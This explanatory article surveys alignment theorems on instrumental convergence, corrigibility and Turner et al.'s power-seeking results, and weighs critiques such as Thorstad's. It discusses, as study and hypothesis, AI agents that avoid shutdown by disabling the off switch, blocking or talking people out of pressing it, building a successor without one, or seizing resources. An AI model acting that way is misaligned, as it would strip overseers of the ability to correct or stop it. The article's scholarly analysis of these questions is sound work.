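# Alignment theorems that were proved correctly and whose assumptions were later disputed

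## What a proof about an idealised agent establishes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some of it is mathematical. A researcher defines an idealised decision-maker and its surroundings exactly, then proves what it would do. The method appeals to people who worry about systems more capable than any they can test. Several of the resulting theorems became well known, and their proofs have held up. But critics, sometimes including the people who proved them, have objected that the assumptions do not fit real AI systems, or that the property proved is not the one anyone wanted.

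### The informal argument

The theorems were attempts to make an older, informal argument precise. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so a capable enough robot would act to prevent being turned off. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear death, and Omohundro thought similar reasoning would lead almost any goal-directed system to acquire resources and to protect its goals from alteration. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single conditional about a chess player and its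 off switch, and complained that very smart people still disputed it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued for the sake of something else, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Later retellings tend to leave out Bostrom's qualifications. His case for self-preservation covers agents whose goals extend some way into the future, and it gives them a reason to survive "to some degree". He also listed circumstances in which an agent would change its own goals, such as when storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is likely to justify. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, which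 is absent from many instrumental goals, such as filing a tax return.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that programmers who find a bug in an ordinary AI system can stop it and change it, but a system with enough autonomy and general intelligence could resist. It could disable the shutdown code, keep people away from the shutdown button, talk them out of pressing it, or build a second system with no button. The paper calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

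Not everyone found the informal argument convincing. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) collects several early replies, including Mark Waser's view that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes others who suspected that the whole concern came from ascribing human motives to machines. Because intuitions differed so much, a proof looked like a way to make progress.

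### The vocabulary of the theorems

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a chess program. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a courier robot, that number might be how many parcels it delivers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose the robot can take a short street, where it delivers ten parcels with probability 0.8 and none otherwise, or a longer road, where it always delivers seven. The short street has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and the longer road has 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the short street.

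Omohundro's talk justified studying agents of this kind by appealing to the expected utility theorem from economics. According to the theorem, any agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can be exploited. The simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will keep travelling and never end up better off. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws in itself, but that is a claim about real systems and is not part of the theorem.

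The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. For example, a cleaning robot might have three states, Dock, Hall and Kitchen, with the hall between the other two. At each step the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, and every move succeeds, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 0.5 to Dock, 0 to Hall and 1 to Kitchen. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, such as "head for the kitchen and stay there". A policy is optimal if no other policy does better on the given reward function.

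Comparing policies takes one more number, the discount rate $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. A robot that stays in the dock collects 0.5 at every later step, which adds up to

$$0.5\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

A robot that leaves gets no reward in the hall and then a reward of 1 at every step from the second onwards, for a discounted total of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. Leaving is better exactly when $\gamma > 0.5$. This proves a small theorem: in this MDP, with this reward function, every optimal policy leaves the dock if $\gamma > 0.5$.

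### The application claim

The cleaning-robot theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows", so it would be true even if nobody had ever built a cleaning robot. Applying it to a real robot in somebody's flat requires a further claim, the application claim, that the robot and the flat meet the assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to hold there. This claim is not part of the proof, so checking the proof more carefully does nothing to support it. It concerns the theorem's modelling assumptions, which are the conditions that represent something about real agents, people or environments.

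The philosopher of science Ronald Giere made the same distinction for science in general in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*. He treats a model as a definition. Classical mechanics defines what a Newtonian particle system is, and this definition makes no claim about the world. The claim that the solar system is such a system is a separate hypothesis, which could be false and which no test can establish with certainty.

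When an application claim fails, the theorem's conclusion may still be true, because valid arguments can reach true conclusions from false premises. In Giere's example from Greek astronomy, earth-centred and sun-centred models accounted for the same observed motions. A critic who shows that real AI systems do not meet a theorem's assumptions has therefore removed one reason for believing the conclusion, but has not shown that those systems are safe or dangerous.

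Researchers in this field often acknowledge the gap between their models and reality. Soares and colleagues, in their model of a shutdown button, assumed that programmers can specify a utility function for shutting down safely, and a footnote calls that assumption "unrealistic". Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that draws on a pool of resources to act in each one. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions, and it picks the best strategy its resources allow. Suppose it is indifferent to what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. Extra resources can only add to the agent's available strategies, so taking them from that region without a lasting loss of resources never leaves the agent worse off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuitions were correct, "at least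 insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They also conceded that separate regions are not entirely realistic, since physical space has no such boundaries.

### Five places where an error can enter

An argument from a theorem to a real system can fail because the proof contains an error, the definitions do not capture the intended concepts, the assumptions do not fit the system, the conclusion does not hold when an assumption is only nearly true, or an informal reading misstates the conclusion. The cleaning robot example illustrates all five problems.

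Errors in a proof are the easiest to settle. Someone who forgot that the robot has to cross the hall would count the kitchen reward one step too early. They would then compare $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and wrongly conclude that an optimal robot leaves the dock at every discount rate above zero. Any reader can find this mistake by redoing the calculation. The proofs in the remaining examples are sound.

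What a proof establishes also depends on its definitions. The manufacturer defines a clean floor as one on which the robot's dust sensor reads zero, and proves that an optimal policy produces a clean floor. A robot that parks with its sensor over one spotless tile satisfies the theorem even if the rest of the kitchen is filthy, because the formal definition of "clean" differs from the ordinary meaning. Omohundro's talk gives a similar example in which a chess robot's utility is the number in the register that counts its wins, so the robot can increase the number directly without playing chess.

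The assumptions may also not fit the machine. Suppose the machine in the flat leaves its dock on a timer at nine each morning, and its program contains no rewards or discount rate. The theorem about optimal policies is still true, but it gives the owner no grounds for predicting what the machine will do at noon. A closed kitchen door would also make the prediction unreliable, because the environment would differ from the model.

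A small error in one assumption can reverse the prediction. Suppose the robot does maximise discounted reward, with $\gamma = 0.51$, and every assumption holds except that the kitchen is worth 0.97 instead of 1. For a kitchen reward of $k$, leaving the dock is better exactly when $k\gamma > 0.5$. With the assumed reward of 1, $k\gamma$ is 0.51, so the robot should leave. With the actual reward of 0.97, it is about 0.495, so the robot stays in the dock for good.

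Finally, someone can read the theorem correctly, agree that it applies, and still overgeneralise it by reporting that "far-sighted robots avoid their chargers". The theorem was about one reward function. If the rewards are swapped, so that the dock is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.5, the optimal robot stays in the dock however far-sighted it is. Small changes of wording can also overstate a result. In the resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent never does worse by taking the resources, but it may still not take them. It has a positive reason to take them only if its best strategy includes some action that it cannot perform without them. The summary "rational agents seize resources" omits that condition.

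### When a simplification does no harm

Every model of an agent is simplified, so "the assumptions are unrealistic" is a weak objection on its own. The economist Robert Solow opened *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* with the sentence "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He argued that theorists should simplify in ways that have little effect on their results. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and said that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic.

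Solow criticised the Harrod–Domar model of economic growth, in which a slight shift in the savings rate or the growth of the labour force leads to growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. He traced this instability to the assumption that firms must use labour and capital in fixed proportions. When he dropped that assumption and kept the others, the instability disappeared. So a useful criticism names the assumption that the conclusion depends on and shows what happens without it. Which assumption that is depends on the question. Solow remarked that ignoring transport costs hardly matters in David Ricardo's theory of trade, whereas those costs are vital in Johann Heinrich von Thünen's work.

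The cleaning robot model shows this contrast at different values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.51$, whether the robot leaves the dock depends on the kitchen's exact reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that reward could fall from 1 to 0.56 and the robot would still leave, so a rough estimate is enough.

The physicist Pierre Duhem made this a requirement on mathematical physics. According to Fletcher's *The Principle of Stability* (2020), Duhem held that deducing one exact statement from another is useless to a physicist without a further proof that the conclusion stays approximately true when the premise is only approximately true. In Fletcher's own version, an inference from a model to the world is justified only if all sufficiently similar models share the inferred property. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the inference is right.

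What counts as "sufficiently similar" depends on the case. Two falling objects with slightly different starting speeds stay close together over any fixed period if the difference is small enough, but given unlimited time they drift arbitrarily far apart. A small enough error in the starting speed therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next minute, but it can make a forecast about the whole future wrong. For theorems about agents, someone has to decide what counts as a nearly optimal policy or a nearly rational person, and mathematics alone does not settle that.

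### The four cases

Each of the four cases makes part of the informal argument exact. In the power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open, which often means avoiding shutdown, is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. The off-switch game models a robot that is unsure what a person wants, and its central theorem gives conditions under which the robot does best to let that person decide whether to switch it off. Utility indifference adjusts a utility function so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not a given event, such as a shutdown, occurs. The agent then has nothing to gain by causing or preventing that event. The Löbian obstacle, which comes from a theorem in logic, hinders an agent that acts only on what it can prove and wants to build a successor that reasons as it does.

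## The power-seeking theorem and how its proof works

Alex Turner and colleagues posted the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2019, published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and revised it until 2023. They wanted to know how far Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot extends to other goals. It can't extend to all of them because, as Turner explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for dying and 0 for anything else should die immediately. So the theorem had to concern what is optimal for *most* reward functions, and proving it required exact definitions of "most", "options" and "power".

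### Options and POWER

The paper begins with an MDP that has no reward function. The environment stays fixed while the reward function varies. All a policy can do in it is determine which states the agent visits and when. A state visit distribution records exactly that. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, it is a list with one number per state, the expected number of visits to that state, with a visit $t$ steps from now counting for $\gamma^t$:

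$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state visited at time $t$ and 0 for every other state. Take the cleaning robot that starts in its dock, crosses the hall and stays in the kitchen. Its list is 1 for Dock, $\gamma$ for Hall and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for Kitchen. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value.

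Rewards come in only at that last step, so the set of all visit distributions available from $s$, which the paper writes as $\mathcal{F}(s)$, describes what the agent can do from there regardless of its goal. This set formalizes the idea of "options". If an agent can stay in either of two states for good, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward. The paper calls such an option dominated, and removing dominated options does not change the best achievable value.

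POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions, and let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of an optimal policy from $s$ under reward function $R$. Then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

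The subtraction removes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The fraction in front rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every later step gives a POWER of 1 at any discount rate. At $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, where the formula is undefined, the paper uses its limit. One action is POWER-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

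### An environment with eight states

In the paper's running example, the agent begins in a start state and can step into a terminal state, which it can never leave, or go left or right. Each side has an entrance that leads to two further states, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. On the right, it can stay in either state forever. On the left, it can stay in one but must leave the other after a single step. The two sides are otherwise identical.

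Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER there is the average of a single draw, $1/2$. In the right-hand room the agent settles in whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages $2/3$, and that is the room's POWER. (The largest of $k$ draws averages $k/(k+1)$, so each additional option adds less than the one before.)

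The left-hand room comes out between these values. Write $x$ for the reward of the state where the agent can stay and $y$ for the reward of the state it has to leave. A very patient agent there can collect $x$ at every step or alternate and average $(x+y)/2$. The better of these two averages $7/12$. For an agent already in the state where it can stay, POWER at a general discount rate is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{6(1+\gamma)},$$

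which approaches $2/3$ as $\gamma$ approaches 0. An agent that cares only about its next step loses nothing by having to move on afterwards, so for that agent the two rooms are equally good.

### What "most" means

These values depend on the choice of uniform, independent rewards. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among the states. With eight states, a reward function that gives each state a different reward has an orbit of $8!=40{,}320$ members. A reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the other seven has an orbit of only eight.

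Let $f_1(R)$ be 1 if going right is optimal under reward function $R$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $f_2(R)$ be the same for going left. The paper's statement that going right is optimal for most reward functions means that, for every $R$,

$$\left|\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}\right|.$$

The same definition covers distributions over reward functions. Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that each action is optimal, or the amounts of POWER that each action leads to, and the orbit consists of the rearranged distributions. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and the inequality becomes an ordinary comparison of two probabilities.

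This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because ties count for neither side and the two counts may be equal. For example, suppose the reward functions in an orbit each give 1 to a single state and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Only going left is optimal when the 1 is on one of the three left-hand states, and only going right is optimal when it is on one of the three right-hand states. Both are optimal when it is on the start state, and neither is when it is on the terminal state. The count is therefore three against three, which satisfies the definition without a majority for going right.

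The definition is demanding in one respect, because the inequality must hold in every orbit, however unusual the reward values. But it gives every rearrangement within an orbit equal weight. The paper concedes in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much we can learn from theorems of this type about the risk from real AI.

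### The swap at the centre of the proof

Why should going right never lose this count? Let $\phi$ be the swap that exchanges each left-hand state with its counterpart on the right and leaves the start and terminal states alone. Applied to a reward function $R$, it carries the left-hand rewards over to the right and the right-hand rewards over to the left. Call the result $\phi R$. Write $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ for the best value the agent can get by going left under $R$, and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ for the best it can get by going right. Now suppose that under $R$ going left is optimal and going right is not. Then

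$$V_{\text{left}}(\phi R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;<\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(\phi R).$$

The strict inequality in the middle is the supposition. The right-hand inequality holds because the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, so once the old left-hand rewards are on the right, it can collect them in all the old ways and some new ones. The left-hand inequality holds because the old right-hand rewards are now on the left, where the agent has fewer ways to collect them. So under $\phi R$ going right is better than going left. Stepping into the terminal state is no better than going right, because its value hasn't changed and was at most $V_{\text{left}}(R)$.

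The swap therefore turns every reward function that makes only left optimal into one in the same orbit that makes only right optimal. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because applying it twice restores the original. So at least as many reward functions in the orbit make only right optimal as make only left optimal. The proof for POWER uses the same chain of inequalities, but with averages over a distribution instead of single values.

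A numerical example shows how a surplus can arise. Suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, and the terminal state has a reward of 5. On the left, the state where the agent can stay has a reward of 9, and the state it has to leave has a reward of 4. The corresponding states on the right have rewards of 6 and 2. Going left therefore earns 9 per step, and going right earns 6. Swapping the left and right rewards reverses these values, so this pair of reward assignments splits evenly, with one favoring each direction.

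If the reward is 3 in the left-hand state where the agent can stay and 8 in the one it has to leave, with 2 and 9 in their respective counterparts on the right, then going right earns 9. Going left earns at most 5.5 on average, by alternating between the two states. After the swap, going right earns 8 and going left still earns at most 5.5, so going right is optimal for both reward functions in this pair. Going left is never the better choice for both reward functions in a pair.

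### The general results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to any finite MDP. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two actions available in state $s$. The main condition is that the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$. In other words, some swap of states turns every visit distribution that begins with $a'$ into one that begins with $a$. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

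- If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most bounded distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) in $s$, then $a$ is optimal for most reward functions, compared with $a'$.

The reachability condition keeps the remaining alternatives out of the swap, as with the terminal state above. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. When $a$ also provides an option that lies outside the copy and is strictly best for some reward function, the reversed "most" statements fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. So the two actions can be tied in some orbits but not in all of them.

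On AXRP, Turner illustrated the proposition with a trip to the grocery store. You can call a friend and ask for a lift, or call and say "I hate you, get out of my life." After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done without the friend's help. Those options match part of the options you have after the polite call, so for most goals the polite call is better. The paper gives a similar example of a robot in a room with a vase, where breaking the vase only removes options.

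Turner also called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". It requires an exact copy. If the corridor on the left side of an environment is one step longer than the corridor on the right, the agent visits the matching places at different times and the obvious swap no longer works, even if the right side leads to a thousand times as many places.

Theorem 6.13 removes much of this difficulty by considering only the average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is how the paper treats a discount rate of 1. Rewards collected on the way to a destination don't affect this average. Each option therefore reduces to its recurrent state distribution, the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. The start state of the small environment has six of these distributions: staying in the terminal state, staying in one of the three states where the agent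 can settle, or alternating within one of the two rooms.

The theorem compares two sets of long-run options, $D$ and $D'$. It requires that $D$ contain a copy of $D'$, and that the options in the two sets share no states with any undominated option outside them. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in $D$ rather than $D'$ is average-optimal, meaning that it achieves the highest possible average reward. Unlike Proposition 6.9, the theorem doesn't require the two routes to match step by step, so it covers many more environments. However, it assumes an agent with unlimited patience.

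Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to one destination at a time. Call a state "lasting" if the agent can choose to stay there forever. Let $D'$ contain only the option of settling in one particular lasting state, and let $D$ contain every other long-run option. If the agent can reach another lasting state with certainty, swapping the two states gives the copy the theorem needs. The two sets together cover every option, so the requirement about shared states holds automatically. For most reward functions, average-optimal policies therefore end up somewhere other than the state in $D'$. If the agent can also reach a third lasting state, the reversed statement is false.

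### From the corollary to shutdown

The corollary is about where an agent ends up and does not directly constrain the route it takes to get there. The paper's example is a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. The result implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle in that exact spot, though they may still drive over it.

Shutdown is different if the model represents it as a terminal state. No action leads out of a terminal state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere can't have passed through one. Since average-optimal policies tend to end up elsewhere, they tend to avoid the shutdown state. This derivation requires a discount rate of 1 and permanent shutdown. If somebody may switch the robot back on, the agent can pass through the off state on the way to other states, and the corollary doesn't imply that average-optimal policies tend to avoid it.

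Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement and discarding the score. In the position they consider, a ghost kills the player at once if the player goes left. The game then stays on a "game over" screen that shows the final configuration, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run options. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the real game's score.

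This example depends on what the screen shows. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen with no other information. Turner replied that average-optimal policies would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Filan suggested that this made infinitely patient agents a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and proposed looking instead at discount rates slightly below 1, where the agent's survival time matters as well as how the game ends.

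### A robot with one off state and two on states

The smallest interesting case is easy to check by hand. A robot has three states, Off, Charging and Sweeping, and starts in Charging. While it is on, it can stay in its current state, switch between Charging and Sweeping, or shut down. Once off, it stays off. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states, one to each, in $3!=6$ ways.

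| Off | Charging | Sweeping | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Sweeping |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Charging |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Sweeping |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Charging |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |

Shutdown is optimal in two of the six cases and staying on is optimal in four. Swapping the rewards of Off and Charging turns each shutdown case into one where the robot should stay in Charging, and swapping the rewards of Off and Sweeping turns each into one where it should move to Sweeping. Each shutdown case therefore corresponds to two cases where staying on is optimal, which gives the ratio of four to two.

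With $n$ lasting on states and $n+1$ different rewards, there are $(n+1)!$ assignments. In $n!$ of them the highest reward falls on Off, so the share of the orbit that makes shutdown optimal is

$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With nine "on" states, the share is one in ten, and with 999 it is one in a thousand. The corollary alone guarantees only that the reward functions that favor shutdown do not outnumber the others. The 2021 paper left open whether more suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the theory beyond optimal policies.

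In this example the robot can reach every destination in one step, so the answer is the same at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The discount rate can matter when some destinations are farther away. Suppose the robot starts in a separate state with two choices, Off or a corridor, and all $n$ lasting on states lie beyond the corridor. At a discount rate of 1, the share of reward assignments that favor Off is still $1/(n+1)$. With $\gamma$ close to 0, the robot effectively compares the reward of Off with the reward of the corridor, and each is higher in half of the assignments. An agent that hardly looks past its next step therefore has no tendency to avoid shutdown, however many lasting on states lie beyond the corridor.

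### The limits that the paper states

The results cover finite MDPs in which the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues note that most real-world tasks are only partially observable, and that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise but did not prove it. Irregular randomness in an environment can make the exact copy required by Theorem 6.13 hard to find, and they left "almost similar" sets of options to future work. Turner told AXRP he suspected that altering one transition by 0.0001 shouldn't make the theorems useless. Until somebody proves this, the theorems do not meet Duhem's requirement for premises that are only approximately true.

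POWER changes continuously as the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1, so an action that is strictly POWER-seeking at 1 is also strictly POWER-seeking at rates close enough to 1. The shutdown result uses the probability that an action is optimal, and the paper leaves the corresponding step for that probability to future work.

Appendix B of the paper shows that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In its example the agent can go north, to a state from which three lasting states are available, or north-east, to a state from which only two of those three are available. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, POWER is $3/4$ to the north and $2/3$ to the north-east. But going north is optimal with probability only $1/3$, and going north-east with probability $2/3$, because going north first is a detour on the way to two of the three lasting states.

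Turner's everyday example, again from AXRP, is a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending a moment on an upgrade would add the missing place and slightly increase the person's power, but someone who wants to be anywhere else should simply go there. The action that increases power can differ from the one most likely to be optimal because POWER averages how much value is available, whereas the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is best across goals. An option that is extremely valuable for a few goals can raise the average without being the best choice for most goals.

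POWER also gives an agent credit for options that it could never find. A person has some policy that would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win the lottery. Appendix C gives the example of an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions to choose from. Going left gives access to two outcomes, each through half of the actions. Going right gives access to three, but two of these each require one specific action. POWER is at least as high on the right for most distributions over reward functions, but an agent that learned by trying actions at random would almost certainly never discover the two rare outcomes. The appendix defines a variant of POWER based on the policies that an agent knows, but the main theorems use the version based on optimal policies.

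The paper does not prove that agents would take resources from humans, which is the part of the informal argument that worries people most. Turner and colleagues conjecture that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment, but they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Their model contains a single agent, and high POWER for that agent is compatible with everybody else doing well. They write in their conclusion that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

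Applying these results to a trained system also requires assuming that a reward function describes the system's goals. A footnote in the paper's revised text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, states this assumption and adds that it is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for victory, and untrue in others. By May 2023 Turner was much harsher, describing *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

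## The dispute over "most reward functions"

Critics of the power-seeking theorems accept the count of rearranged reward functions that the theorems rest on, but dispute whether it is evidence about the goals that AI systems will have.

Turner and colleagues raised this problem themselves. Besides noting in the footnote that some rearrangements are more likely than others, they grant in their discussion section that we know something about where reward functions come from, since designers "usually try to specify a good reward function". But they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking. That last point is a conjecture about engineering, and their theorems don't cover it.

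The robot with the states Off, Charging and Sweeping shows how much the weighting matters. Four of its six reward assignments favor staying on. Suppose its designers want it to accept shutdown and succeed nine times out of ten. The two assignments favoring Off then have a combined probability of 0.9, so the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of only 0.1, even though the count is still four to two. With $n$ lasting on states, shutdown has a probability of one half if each assignment that favors it is $n$ times as likely as each of the others. A designer who can simply give Off the highest reward exceeds that ratio even with 999 on states.

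Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the goal, because they also cover a single, known reward function. Thorstad asks what counting rearranged versions of that function could then mean. It can't be a prediction about that particular agent, which maximises the rewards it actually has. It could mean that the agent's makers might easily have given it rearranged rewards, but that requires an argument that designers and training environments are that unreliable. Thorstad calls the missing assumption "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement.

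Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues the point further with an agent in the eight-state environment. The agent values the terminal state at 3, the two states inside the left-hand room at 2, the two inside the right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. These rewards can be rearranged among the states in 1,680 distinct ways. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, 1,210 of these arrangements make some other destination strictly better than shutdown. This raises the question of whether the agent was lucky to end up with values that favor shutdown.

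Thorstad compares the argument to the case of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best choice. This doesn't mean the person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because people don't acquire their values through random assignment.

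### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Designer neutrality is one of five challenges in Thorstad's 2024 working paper. Another, "premise shifting", concerns the gap between what the theorems prove and what the argument for catastrophe requires. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

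Shutdown avoidance doesn't fill this gap. It answers the objection that we could always switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to think that a system would try. The formal definition of POWER doesn't help much either, because it depends on the distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down, the terminal state has the most POWER. With other distributions, an agent that increases its POWER might be getting into a better position to save whales rather than to take over.

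Two more of Thorstad's challenges concern the kind of agent in the models. He calls it a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity against active opposition, yet with a mind simple enough for a basic reinforcement-learning model to capture. He also objects to the agents' "amorality". Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks defenders need to argue, not just assume, that a far more capable system would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering everybody. A defender can reply that an agent may see a reason without being moved by it. Thorstad accepts this, but says that the lack of motivation also needs an argument.

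### Dreamland

The remaining challenge, "threat durability", is that a danger is not serious if it has an easy technical fix. Thorstad's example of such a fix is Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

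If the agent can also stay where it is, three dream states are enough to contain a copy of everything it could do in either room of the eight-state environment. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions, compared with entering either room. A larger network of dream states strengthens the effect. For the robot with nine lasting on states, a single off state was optimal in only one tenth of the rearrangements. If designers replace the off state with 81 dream states and the robot is very patient, dreaming is optimal in $81/(81+9)$, or nine tenths, of the rearrangements.

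Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would choose to dream, but then the threat has a simple remedy. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, and would value all the dream states about as much as being switched off. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this second answer, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

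The remedy in the first answer works only if the agent's rewards vary as much between dream states as they do between states of the outside world. A courier robot that values only delivered parcels would get no reward from dreaming about sheep, however many there were. Designers who could make it care about sheep could presumably make it care about shutting down, and wouldn't need Dreamland. If people can still cut the power to a dreaming machine, an agent that wants to dream forever also has a reason to secure its power supply first.

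Defenders can say more in reply to the second answer than Thorstad allows. They can agree that the agent treats all the dream states as the same, and then count only the outcomes it distinguishes. Turner has extended the theorems in this direction, to rewards that depend on features of a state, provided that swapping features corresponds to swapping states. If being off and counting sheep are a single outcome to the agent, while the outside world offers it many different ones, most rearrangements again favor staying on. But this argument adds a premise about which differences the agent cares about. The premise is plausible for a great many goals, but the theorem does not support it.

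### How the choice of states changes the count

In online debates about the paper, critics had already pointed out the same sensitivity. One proposed adding a complete log of the agent's actions to the description of each state. Suppose a robot first chooses Off or On and then presses button A or B, and only the final state matters. If the buttons do nothing once the robot is off, there are three final states (off, on after A, on after B), and Off is best in a third of the rearrangements. With a log that records button choices even when they have no effect, there are four final states, two of which come after Off, so Off is best in half of the rearrangements. The log removes the tendency to avoid shutdown, although the robot and its surroundings are otherwise the same.

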